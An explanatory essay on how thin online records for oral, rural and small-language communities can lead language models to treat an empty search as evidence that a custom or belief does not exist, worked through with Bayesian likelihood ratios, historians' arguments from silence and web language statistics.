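# Uneven online documentation of viewpoints and what language models infer from missing evidence

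## What it means for a view to leave no record online

Language models learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. They power AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use heavily to look things up. Around half of ChatGPT queries seek practical guidance or information, according to a 2025 study cited in *Holes in the web*, a Cornell University researcher's Aeon essay on knowledge that never reached the internet. What a model can report about a community's beliefs and customs depends largely on what people have written down and made accessible to software. Speakers of small languages, rural people, some religious groups and peoples with oral traditions leave few written traces online. When a model finds no record of a group's beliefs or customs, it may answer as if they didn't exist.

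Suppose a user asks a language model whether families in a certain market town, a century ago, buried their dead with a handful of seed grain. The town had a weekly newspaper, its churches kept burial registers, and the municipal archive has put much of this online. The model searches, finds no mention of the custom, and answers that there is no evidence of it. The user then asks the same question about a nearby hill village, where people tell their history aloud and nobody has written much of it down. The model again finds nothing and gives the same answer.

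The answer about the town is better founded than the answer about the village. If the townspeople had buried grain with their dead, a reporter or a priest would probably have mentioned it, so the absence of any mention is evidence against the custom. In the village nobody was taking notes, so the search would very probably find nothing whether or not the custom existed. Given an estimate of how likely each record was to mention the custom if people practised it, one can calculate how much the two absences differ as evidence.

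### Where a model's information comes from

One of a model's two sources is its training corpus, the text it learns from. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or word fragment, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. After trillions of such steps, the model can reproduce a good deal of what the texts contained, but it has no stored copy of them to consult and no index of what they were.

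Developers describe these corpora in broad terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Some of the web text comes from the company's own crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. The crawler skips pages that site owners ask it not to visit and pages that require a password or sign-in, so it cannot collect elders' stories that a village association posts in a members-only group. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of text and also lists a portion from physical texts that the company acquired. The entry for audio is "not applicable", so a recording of someone speaking can inform such a model only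 after a person or a program has transcribed it.

Public summaries of training content list the sources used to train a model. European Union law now requires them, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for their contents. The Commission asks for the main datasets and a summary of the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content. It does not ask for the exact mix of sources, and a small local history site is unlikely to make the top 10 percent. Compliance is also patchy. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a page that tracks and grades these summaries, lists 80 of them and 46 models for which the lab could find none. The lab gives the summary for Claude Opus 5 a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+.

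A developer would need an independent inventory of what people believe and do to list what a corpus lacks, and no such inventory exists. There is not even an inventory of the web. Common Crawl is a large public archive of web pages and one of the sources for Claude Opus 5. When asked what percentage of the web it contains, Thompson (2022) replied in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* that the question has no answer, because servers generate many pages on the fly and so there is no "entire" web to measure against. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) adds that Common Crawl is not a representative sample of the web.

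The other source is retrieval, which means looking up documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from. The lookup is often a web search, and search engines have gaps of their own. According to Google's guide to how its search works, crawlers download pages, software analyses them and stores the results in an index, and the engine then picks pages from the index that match a query. There is no central registry of web pages, so the crawlers find most pages through links from pages they already know or through lists that site owners submit. Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or show any given page. The engine returns a ranking of matching pages with no estimate of coverage, meaning how much of the subject the index records, so an empty result for the town looks the same as an empty result for the village.

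A developer that knows of a gap can warn the model about it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a passage about an export-control suspension from the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5. The suspension took place after the model's training data ended. In the passage, Anthropic gives the facts, tells the model not to deny that the suspension happened, and has it check for newer information when it can search. Anthropic evidently thought that a model with no trace of an event in its training might deny the event. The company could write that notice because its staff had lived through the suspension, but nobody is in a position to write one for the village's burial customs.

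### Three statements that answers run together

"Nobody holds this view" is a claim about people, and one person who holds the view refutes it. "There is no evidence for this view" is a claim about a record, and it is ambiguous in two ways. It may mean that nothing shows anyone holds the view or that nothing shows the view is correct, and it may mean that no evidence exists or only that one search found none. "This view is false" is a claim about the world, and counting the people who hold the view does not settle whether it is false.

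With a custom, the only question is whether people practised it. If a model searches a village's records and finds no mention of grain in graves, it can report that, but it can't conclude that the villagers never put grain there. Beliefs are more complicated because whether people hold a belief and whether it is true are separate questions, and a thin written record may answer neither.

The Catholic Church teaches transubstantiation, the doctrine that the bread and wine at Mass become the body and blood of Christ. When the Pew Research Center (2019) asked US Catholics what they believed and what they thought the church taught, 43 percent said that the bread and wine are symbols and that this is the church's position. They are mistaken about the church's position, and this common mistake leaves little writing behind because people who take a view for official teaching seldom have a reason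 to publish an argument for it. A reader of the church's own documents would find the doctrine but no sign of the confusion, which came to light because pollsters asked about it.

The exact size of the group depends on how the question is worded. Church Life Journal describes an earlier survey in which 33 percent of adult Catholics neither believed that Christ is really present in the bread and wine nor knew that the church teaches it, while another 17 percent believed it without knowing that it was church teaching. In a later survey reported by the Catholic magazine America (2023), 48 percent chose "only symbolically present" on one question, but 57 percent said yes to a follow-up asking whether they personally believed Christ is truly present. Results that vary this much are a poor guide to what Catholics privately believe, but they do not suggest that confusion about the teaching is rare.

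The opposite case comes from medicine. In the spring of 1993, an unknown illness began killing young, healthy people in the Four Corners region of the southwestern United States, including members of the Navajo, or Diné. Ten people died within eight weeks. Investigators from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were considering a new influenza, an environmental poison or an unrecognised pathogen. The American Society for Microbiology's *How Indigenous Knowledge Helped Solve a Mysterious Outbreak* (2024) recounts that Diné elders told the investigators of similar outbreaks in 1918 and 1933, each after unusually wet years. Rain had brought a large crop of pinyon nuts in 1993 too, which fed a surge in mice. The elders warned people to avoid deer mice and prairie dogs and to seal their food.

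Before the outbreak, medicine had no record of a hantavirus making anyone sick in the Western Hemisphere, where scientists had found the viruses only in rodents. Using genetic and antibody tests and examining more than 1,700 mice, scientists then identified a new hantavirus that people catch from rodent droppings, especially those of the deer mouse. In the CDC's educational video *Preventing Hantavirus Disease* (1994), Ben Muneta, an epidemiologist at the Indian Health Service, said the traditional account of the mouse as carrier was "strikingly similar" to what scientists were learning about the disease. Evergreen State College's *Teaching Notes* on the outbreak quote later CDC pages in which the agency conceded that Navajo medical tradition recognised a similar disease and tied it to mice.

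The tests confirmed the link with mice, but they could not show that the outbreaks of 1918 and 1933 were the same disease. That claim still rests on what the elders remembered. In early 1993, a reviewer who searched the medical literature for a deadly lung disease that people in New Mexico catch from mice could have correctly written "no evidence". The reviewer would have been wrong to conclude that no such disease existed or that nobody believed it did.

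Many undocumented views have no such resolution. The Aeon essay opens with the writer's father, whose doctors recommended surgery for a tumour on his tongue that showed signs of malignancy. He put off the operation and secretly took a herbal preparation from traditional Siddha medicine, and after some months the tumour was gone. His son still finds it hard to believe that the herbs made it disappear. Nobody knows whether they did, because a single recovery with nothing to compare it to can't settle the question.

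### Where a view can drop out

Between the people who hold a view and a model's answer there are seven points of loss.

1. Never written: people pass the view on only in speech, as the Neeruganti, a community that managed the lakes of Bengaluru in India for centuries, have done with their knowledge of water.
2. Not published online: someone has written the view down, but only in a notebook, a printed book or an archive without a website.
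3. Not crawled: the text is on the web, but crawlers never fetch it, because no page they know links to it, the site's owner bars them, or it sits behind a login.
4. Filtered out: a crawler fetches the page, and the developer's software then discards it before training as a duplicate or because a quality filter, a program that scores how good text looks, rates it too low.
5. Not recalled: the page enters the training corpus, but so few other texts repeat its content that the model cannot reproduce it when a user asks.
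6. Not retrieved: a search at the time of the question fails to return the page, because the index lacks it or ranks it too far down.
7. Not mentioned: the model could produce the view, from training or from a search result, and leaves it out of an answer where it would be relevant.

The order is loose. For instance, a search can recover a page that a filter removed from the training corpus, but neither training nor search can recover what nobody wrote. It also matters which of the early losses has occurred. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) reports that Bengali makes up less than 0.5 percent of web content, though it has roughly 285 million speakers and a literary history of more than 1,400 years. The paper attributes this mainly to the economics of producing content and a lack of investment in Bengali material online. Much of the missing Bengali material already exists on paper,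 and someone could scan it. The lake-keepers' knowledge is held by a few elders, and such knowledge is lost when the people who hold it die.

Sometimes people knowingly leave out undocumented practices. The Aeon essay describes a chatbot that gives farming advice to more than 8 million farmers in Asia and Africa, mostly from the databases of governments and international development organisations. A senior leader on the project acknowledged that the answers omit local practices that might well work, because the research literature does not document them. Using recognised sources helps the organisation defend itself if advice turns out badly, which is a reasonable concern when a mistake can ruin a harvest. But a farmer who asks about a local practice and gets no answer learns only that the database does not cover it, not whether it works.

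Omission at the last step can also have a statistical cause. The same essay gives an invented example in which 60 percent of the mentions of favourite foods in a corpus are of pizza, 30 percent of pasta and 10 percent of biryani. If someone asks a model about favourite foods a hundred times, pizza may come up well over 60 times and biryani hardly at all, because models tend to favour the most probable continuation. A minority view can therefore be in the corpus, and the model may even have learned it, yet it may never appear in an answer to a general question.

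### Thin records, neglected records and records by outsiders

A thinly documented community is a group whose beliefs and practices leave few written, public and searchable records for its size. The definition accounts for size because a small population alone does not explain a lack of records. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) calls languages with many speakers but little digital presence "Invisible Giants", and places 27 percent of languages with substantial speaker bases in this category.

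Models also leave out groups that have an enormous written record. Large religions have libraries of scripture and commentary, much of it online, yet models often omit religion where it would be relevant. Researchers have measured this pattern, which is called omissive bias. A direct question helps distinguish it from a gap in what the model learned. If a model describes a group's view accurately when a user asks for it by name, the model had learned the view but wasn't mentioning it. If the answer is empty or vague enough to fit any group, the model probably never learned the view, and rewording the question won't help.

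Corpora reflect who publishes online and in which languages, according to research cited in *Alignment Debt* (2025), a paper on the hidden work of making AI usable. The people who publish about a community are often not its members. Spanish missionaries, for example, chose the name "Navajo" for the Diné. During the 1993 outbreak, the press wrote a great deal about the Diné and called the illness the "Navajo disease", after which businesses turned Navajo people away. That coverage added to the volume of text about them but recorded little of what their elders knew.

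Even researchers who want to check models against a community's own words may have to rely on translations. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) compared the output of two models with three Indian traditions: the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. It used 11, 21 and 10 reference passages respectively, all in English translation. The numbers are uneven because few good translations are freely available. A model could match the Pabuji passages closely and still be far from what a singer in Rajasthan performs. Some projects try to work more directly from what people say. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) describes one that uses speech recognition to turn audio from rural communities in the Indian state of Karnataka into searchable text.

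An outsider's account can also make a thin record look fuller than it is. Suppose a district officer spent a week in the hill village and wrote ten pages about its land disputes, which a library later put online. A model that searches for the village will find those pages. They don't mention grain in graves, but the officer may have left it out because he didn't attend a funeral, or there may never have been any grain.

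## When silence counts as evidence

The district officer's ten pages don't mention grain in graves. How much this should lower belief that the custom existed depends on two probabilities. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a search would find a record of the custom if the villagers practised it. The false-report probability, f, is the chance that a search would find a record even if they never did, perhaps because a traveller confused two villages.

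If the custom is real, a search finds nothing with probability 1 − d. If it isn't, a search finds nothing with probability 1 − f. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of silence, which is how probable an empty search is if the claim is true compared with how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

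The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a likelihood ratio near 0 nearly rules the claim out.

The numbers here and in what follows are invented to show the arithmetic. Someone starts out thinking the custom is equally likely to be real or not, and f is 0.02 for both places. In the town, which has a newspaper and burial registers, d is 0.9. The ratio is then 0.1/0.98, or about 0.10, and the person's belief that the custom is real falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

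In the village, a search can find a record of the custom only after several steps. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that anyone wrote the custom down, a 0.5 chance that such a text went online, a 0.6 chance that a crawler fetched it and the index kept it, and a 0.5 chance that the search then returned it. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so d is their product, 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.045. The ratio is 0.955/0.98, or about 0.97, and belief stays at about 49 percent.

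Even odds are a high starting estimate for an unusual custom. Someone who starts at 5 percent ends, after the empty search, at about 0.5 percent for the town and 4.9 percent for the village. A model that answers "probably not" about the village may therefore be right, but because few places bury grain with their dead; the empty search adds almost nothing. The starting estimate can also be high, since people who ask about such a specific custom have often heard of it from someone. If a user's grandmother described it and that justifies starting at 80 percent, the empty search lowers the estimate to 29 percent for the town and leaves it at about 80 percent for the village.

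The ratio can even exceed 1. If villagers hide a rite from strangers while their neighbours make up stories about them, d might be 0.01 and f 0.05. Finding nothing would then be very slight evidence that the rite exists.

### Why searching again adds little

An assistant with a search tool can rephrase a query twenty times in a few seconds. Multiplying by the ratio once for each empty search is correct only if the searches are independent, meaning that one search failing doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. The searches in the village example aren't independent, because they all depend on whether anybody wrote the custom down.

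We can see the size of the error by setting f to zero, so that no false reports exist, and keeping the village's other figures. If the custom is real, there is a 70 percent chance that nobody wrote it down, in which case every search fails. If somebody did, suppose each search has an independent 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of finding the text. The probability that n searches all fail is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85ⁿ, which never drops below 0.7.

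| Empty searches | Belief if the searches were independent | Belief with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 39% | 43% |
| 20 | 28% | 42% |
| 100 | 1% | 41% |

The limit is 0.7/1.7, or about 41 percent, and more searches cannot push the probability below it. Someone who multiplied a hundred times would be almost certain that the custom never existed, even though the evidence should barely have changed their view.

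Even the right-hand column overstates how much failed searches should lower belief, because whether the text went online is also settled before the searches begin. Only 15 percent of true customs in this example are both written down and online, so web searches alone can't take belief below 46 percent, however many fail. If all the searches use one index, which holds 9 percent of true customs, the limit is 48 percent. The same problem arises when a model produces nothing about a custom from its training and then finds nothing on the web, because customs that were never written down or put online are missing from both sources.

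A second check helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. A visit to the district archive could turn up a notebook that never went online. Learning about a custom that nobody wrote down requires asking the villagers.

### The historian's argument from silence

Historians have long inferred that something didn't happen because a source who should have mentioned it didn't. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, traces how two philosophers tried to say when this inference is sound. In 1966, John Lange tried to turn the argument into a valid deduction. Historians would broadly agree that an argument from silence is conclusive if it meets certain requirements, but Lange concluded that real cases need a probabilistic version. He recognized that this version is hard to apply because a historical event may be the only one of its type, which leaves no frequency for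 estimating the chance that a historian would have heard of it. He thought historians would have to keep relying on their hunches.

In 2014 Timothy McGrew broke the argument from silence into three questions. If the event happened, how probable is it that a given writer noticed it? If he noticed it, how probable is it that he recorded it? If he recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that today's historians know of it? Multiplying the three answers gives an estimate of d, the probability that historians would know of a record by that writer if the event had happened. If each answer is 0.9, someone who starts at even odds and finds no record should become 79 percent confident that the event didn't happen. If each is only 0.67, that confidence stays below 60 percent, so the silence is weak evidence even though every step was probable.

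Many of these arguments are weakest at the recording step, especially when they concern beliefs. Milstead quotes the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman, who argues that the writer of Mark's Gospel didn't believe that Jesus existed before his birth or was born to a virgin, since he would "surely" have mentioned it. The word "surely" takes the place of an estimate of how likely he was to mention such beliefs. People don't write down everything they believe, and they often leave out what their readers take for granted.

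In Milstead's main case, Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own writings are mostly lost, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who had read far more early Christian literature than survives today and doesn't report that Papias mentioned either Gospel. J. B. Lightfoot objected at the time that Cassels was inferring what Papias didn't know from what Eusebius didn't say about him. Milstead therefore asks McGrew's three questions twice, once about Papias and once about Eusebius. Confidence that Papias didn't know those Gospels rises from 50 to almost 79 percent if all six answers are 0.95, but only to 50.7 percent if all six are 0.6.

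Six factors of 0.6 multiply to about 0.047, which is almost exactly the village's d. The cases are also alike in substance, because much of what a model has about the village comes from outsiders. When it infers that villagers don't do something, it is often relying on the absence of that practice from a visitor's account, though the villagers may never have told him about it.

McGrew's product covers only one route by which evidence could reach us, so the true d may be higher. If a reporter, a priest and a diarist in the town each had a 54 percent chance of leaving a mention that a search would find, and they wrote independently, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.46³, or about 90 percent. But if the townspeople were ashamed of the custom, all three may have kept quiet for the same reason, and d would be much lower.

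Lange's worry about one-of-a-kind events is less serious for customs, because a village has many customs and one can check how many of the known ones a given record mentions.

### What the search has to be like

Textbooks of informal logic have long listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. It concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown that it is true. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) point out that calling this a fallacy looks odd to scientists, who draw conclusions from negative results all the time. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that the textbook examples are weak because of their particular premises and conclusions, not because of their form.

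Bertrand Russell's teapot is the standard example of silence as weak evidence. Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. We would fail to see it whether or not it was there, so the likelihood ratio is 1. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) describe this using epistemic closure, which a searcher has when the search covers all the relevant information. A search engine lacks closure about a village whose history is passed on orally, just as observers on Earth lack it about teapots in space. Full closure is rare, but the likelihood ratio also works for searches that cover most of a subject or very little of it.

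Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives three conditions under which an empty search must lower belief in a claim. The searcher must not already be certain of the claim, the evidence sought must be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false (d > f), and the searcher must take account of everything else they know. In his example of the last condition, the absence of bear tracks in the snow outside a cabin would normally suggest that no bear has come by, but if a friend staying there always covers up bear tracks, their absence is not evidence either way.

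Stephens also insists that somebody must have searched. If he never looks outside, he won't see tracks whether or not a bear came, and d and f are both about zero. This condition is easy to miss with a language model, because the sentence "there is no evidence of this custom" reads the same whether the model searched thoroughly or answered from memory without looking anything up. A search that fails, such as a query that times out, should not count as evidence of absence either. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets aside a similar case, in which an expedition's truck breaks down on the way to look for fossils, since nobody would count that as evidence against the fossils.

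Stephens's conditions show which way belief in a claim should move, but not how far, as he says himself, or whether one should reject the claim once other evidence is considered.

How much silence should change a belief depends partly on why the source might have stayed silent. Young and colleagues tested whether people take this into account. They had 325 British participants read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignores a question about a tax reform. When the politician would have liked to say yes, participants took the silence as a sign that the answer was no. This inference was stronger when the politician was the finance minister than when he was a junior member with no access to the figures, and stronger when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, than in the street. A separate group of 49 people estimated the politicians' bias, expertise and need to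 be accurate. From these estimates, the researchers' model predicted about 98 percent of the variation in participants' average answers across the eight dialogues.

Eight averages from one invented scenario can't show that people judge archival evidence well, but the pattern carries over to written sources. If a missionary spent years looking for pagan burial rites and wrote home about every one he found, letters that mentioned none would be good evidence that there were none. The district officer's silence is weaker evidence because he came about land.

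### "I would have heard about it by now"

Few people search archives before they reject a surprising claim. They reason that if it were true, they would have heard. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this inference in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) and in a book a year earlier. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out the five conditions that Goldberg requires before such a belief can amount to knowledge:

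- Source existence: some person or organisation is disposed to report on matters of this kind.
- Reliable coverage: that source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
- Sufficient interval: enough time has passed for the source to discover the fact and report it.
- Silence: the person has come across no such report.
- Receptivity: the person would have come across a report if there had been one.

A New Yorker who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States can dismiss the claim if she has seen no news of it, because national newspapers would report a war within the hour and she would see the report. In the likelihood-ratio rule, these two conditions make d high, and the absence of a report is the observation.

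Goldberg separates knowledge from justification. To be justified in the belief, a person must also be sensitive to the social conditions that make good coverage likely. A model that gives the same "no evidence" answer about the town and the village lacks this sensitivity, even if it happens to be right about both.

Bayruns García's cases show how the inference goes wrong when the sources cover some people badly. Jim, a white worker in 1980s Detroit, hears that police keep stopping Black drivers in a colleague's neighbourhood for no reason. He dismisses the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the story the claim is true, but racial injustice has kept it out of the paper. Reporters may disbelieve Black witnesses, and newspapers that would cover the stops lack money and distribution. In another case, a man in eighteenth-century Philadelphia rejects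 a rumour that settlers attacked a Native American village, because the *Pennsylvania Gazette* hasn't mentioned it. The rumour is false, but his belief is still unjustified because the *Gazette* rarely reported such attacks when they did happen.

The Philadelphia case matters for anyone who grades a model's answers, because a correct "no" about a thinly documented community may rest on an inference that will fail next time. Reading a second paper wouldn't have helped Jim much if the same prejudice kept the story out of both.

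In *Social Epistemic Warrant? You're Covered!*, Levy (2026) describes another kind of case where Goldberg's inference fails. Suppose a video gives a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of the Santorini volcano. A layperson can't reject the date by reasoning that a change in expert opinion would have made the news, because the topic is too esoteric for the media to report promptly. Levy regards this as a small loss, since coverage still protects the broad beliefs that public policy and people's own decisions depend on. That is fair for climate science but less reassuring for a hill village, because nearly everything about the village is esoteric to the media, including matters central to the people who live there.

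Levy adds that people can wrongly believe they have coverage and may be unable to detect the mistake by introspection. Someone who dismisses a good objection to bad science may reason in exactly the same way as someone who dismisses a bad objection to good science. Conversation can sometimes expose the error. Hundleby, in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's inference as a special case of the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton's view that a question closes through argument between people. Goldberg's version keeps that exchange to a minimum, so a villager has little opportunity to reply that her family does bury grain.

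### When no argument turns up

Arguments that a belief is true can be missing, as well as records of what people do or believe. In *What I Do Not Believe, and Other Essays* (1971), the philosopher N. R. Hanson remarked that he had not seen a good argument for the existence of God, and he took that as a good argument against God's existence. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, work out when this reasoning is valid.

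Eva and Hartmann consider a person who doesn't know how many good arguments for a claim exist. They assume that the more good arguments there are, the more probable the claim is and the less likely the person is to have found none. They also assume that if the person learned the exact number, having found none so far would make no further difference to the claim's probability. They prove that under these conditions, finding no argument lowers the probability of the claim, provided that the number really does affect both probabilities.

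The condition about finding arguments fails for an oral tradition. Suppose a belief has either no good arguments or three, with equal probability, and is 30 percent likely to be true if it has none and 70 percent likely if it has three. Where believers publish their arguments, a search might miss all three only 20 percent of the time, so finding none lowers the probability that the belief is true from 50 to about 37 percent. Where they argue aloud, a search might miss all three 95 percent of the time, so finding none lowers it only to about 49 percent.

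Eva and Hartmann also note that if there is no good argument against the belief, the same theorem counts that absence in the belief's favour. A person who counts only the missing arguments on one side is ignoring part of the evidence. Hanson's defence was that claims of existence are special, because there is no separate proof that green goblins, for example, don't exist, only the lack of any reason to think they do. Eva and Hartmann call this position controversial and limit their result to cases where it is proper to consider one side alone. A model that reports "no good arguments" for a community's religious belief should at least have looked equally hard for arguments against it.

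### Two slogans

When Stephens's conditions hold, finding no evidence of something is evidence that it is absent. A person's belief before a search is a weighted average of what they would believe after finding something and what they would believe after finding nothing. If finding something would raise that belief, finding nothing must lower it. The saying "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false in these cases if taken literally. Statisticians often use it, as did Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, in 2002, when inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

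The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is true if "evidence" means proof. Cook (2011) makes this point with two animals. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence that dodos are extinct, though not proof. Scientists thought the coelacanth, a fish they knew only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. The likelihood ratio helps explain why the inference about the coelacanth failed and the one about the dodo has not. People would very likely notice a large flightless bird on an inhabited island, but a fish in deep water can easily go unseen.

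The slogan also holds when nobody has looked for evidence. Stephens gives the example of a drug whose side effects no one has investigated. He suspects that part of the slogan's appeal comes from clinical trials, where a badly designed study may find no difference between a drug and a placebo because it had little chance of detecting one (a low d).

Econlib, an economics site, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's opposite slogan that, in probability theory, absence of evidence is "always" evidence of absence. This is mathematically correct when finding the evidence would support the claim. Yudkowsky adds that the evidence of absence may be very weak, as with gaps in the fossil record, because fossils rarely form. The slogan is misleading without that qualification. In the village example, the empty search lowers belief in the custom by less than one percentage point. A user who reads "there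 is no evidence that villagers did this" will probably lower their belief by much more.

The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed reading the statisticians' slogan charitably, as saying that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. This reading fits the village but not the town, where an empty search cuts the odds by a factor of about ten. Neither slogan includes d, which is needed to tell the two cases apart.

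### What to conclude when nobody knows d

Strevens turns this into an objection. Everyone can agree that failing to find a fossil counts to some degree against the animal's existence. But the degree depends on how the animal lived, whether its remains fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists will put different numbers on all of these. Strevens argues that without an agreed number, they have no objective way to decide whether an empty dig means that the animal probably never existed or that they haven't looked nearly hard enough.

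A successful dig doesn't have this problem. If the animal never existed, nobody can find its fossil, so f is zero and a single find proves the animal existed, however small d was. Strevens therefore suggests, without endorsing the statisticians' slogan, reading it as the claim that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. He admits that the result is rather extreme, since no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence unless the search covered every possible place.

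He is right that nobody has an exact d for the village. But many conclusions need only a range. Start again from even odds with f at 0.02:

| Place | Plausible range of d | Belief after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.6 to 0.95 | 29% down to 5% |
| Village | 0.01 to 0.2 | 50% down to 45% |
| A place about which little is known | 0.1 to 0.9 | 48% down to 9% |

People who disagree about d can still agree that the custom is unlikely in the town and that the search was nearly worthless for the village. Strevens's objection has force only in the last row, where the empty search counts against the custom by an unknown amount.

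Silence lowers belief from even odds to 10 percent only if d is at least 0.89, and to 25 percent only if d is at least 0.67. Someone who can't put a number on d may still be sure that a web search finds fewer than nine in ten of the village's customs, and that is enough to rule out a confident "no".

A single weak step limits d. If at most 30 percent of customs were ever written down, d can't exceed 0.3 however good the search engine is, and belief can't fall below about 42 percent. To show that an empty search is strong evidence, one has to defend every step from the event to the search result, because any one weak step makes the evidence weak.

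Uncertainty about d needs more care when there are several searches. Suppose d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. For one empty search, using the average, 0.5, is correct and lowers belief in the custom from even odds to about 34 percent. Using 0.5 again for a second empty search would lower it to 21 percent, but the correct figure is 30 percent. If the custom is real, the first failure makes the low value of d more likely, so the second failure is less surprising. This is the problem of shared causes again, because the same uncertainty about the record affects both searches.

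The same reasoning applies to the officer's visit, which lasted a week. If the village held about one funeral a month, the chance of one during his stay was at most about one in four. Unless somebody told him about the grain, d for his ten pages is at most 0.25, and a reader who began at even odds should still give the custom at least a 43 percent chance of having existed.

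## Who writes and publishes, and who does not

The village example assumed a 0.3 chance that anyone wrote a custom down and a 0.5 chance that the text then went online. Nobody has measured these chances for real communities, but figures on internet use, newspaper closures and the languages people publish in suggest where they are low.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not. In urban areas, 82 percent of people are online, compared with 63 percent in rural areas. The gap is much wider between high-income countries, where 93 percent are online, and low-income countries, where 32 percent are. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1 percent of national income per person, about three times the level considered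 affordable.

### Readers and writers

The ITU counts anyone who has gone online in the past three months as an internet user, including someone who watches videos on a cousin's phone and may never post anything publicly. In Bangladesh, according to Roy and Roy, 36.5 percent of rural people and 71.4 percent of urban people use the internet, but only 9.2 percent of households own a computer. A family that shares one phone and pays for data by the gigabyte can read and send messages, but it is unlikely to build a website about, for example, its burial customs.

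Among people with good access, a minority also does most of the public writing. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that the most active quarter of US adults on Twitter had written 97 percent of that group's tweets.

Much of what everyone else writes goes into private chats. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li) concedes that it may underestimate how much people use small languages online, because it could not count WhatsApp or text messages, but argues that private messages don't train models anyway. That is a fair defence of the measure, but the missing messages still matter when interpreting what a model leaves out. A web crawler cannot distinguish a community that writes only in private messages from one where nobody can write.

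A few prolific publishers can also make up a surprisingly large share of a language's public record. *Chitrakshara* (2026) describes a dataset of text and images from Indian-language websites. The dataset draws mostly on news portals, but its fourth-largest source is the Hindi pages of the Chinese trading site Alibaba. Its sixth-largest is a Tamil blog on Islam, well ahead of the Tamil editions of two large news portals. Someone counting pages would conclude that Tamil writing on Islam is plentiful, though the blog may give only one person's views.

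### Shares of the web by language

Common Crawl reports which languages its pages are in. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) says that English was the main language of 40.6 percent of pages in the July 2026 crawl, Turkish of 1.35 percent, Persian of 0.70 percent and Arabic of 0.65 percent. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on testing models in many languages, gives a figure of 1.15 percent for Czech. Arabic has roughly thirty times as many speakers as Czech, so Czech has about fifty times as many pages per speaker.

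Deepak Varuvel Dennison's Aeon essay makes a similar comparison with somewhat older figures. About 7.5 percent of the world's people speak Hindi, which made up 0.2 percent of Common Crawl. About 20 percent speak English, which made up 44 percent. English therefore had about 80 times as many pages per speaker.

Tagalog and Khmer each account for only about 0.01 percent of crawled pages. In a crawl of two billion pages, that would be 200,000 pages for each national language, including shop listings. *M-GATE* attributes Tagalog's small share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. A view that Filipinos discuss at home in Tagalog may therefore appear online in English or not at all.

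The table has no figures for most languages because the program that identifies them can recognise only 160, according to Common Crawl. The world has more than 7,000 languages, so about 98 percent can't appear in the table, however much their speakers publish. The table also covers only HTML pages and counts only the main language of each. Counting websites instead of pages also changes the shares. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026.

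Khanna and Li tried to compare all 7,613 languages in the catalogue Ethnologue. They gave each language a vitality score, which combines its number of first-language speakers with a rating of how well parents pass it on to children and how much institutions support it. A second score, digitality, measures its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, a catalogue of language archives and Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. They subtracted vitality from digitality to get a representation score, which is negative when a language is weaker online than its vitality would suggest. They then sorted the languages into four groups.

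| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

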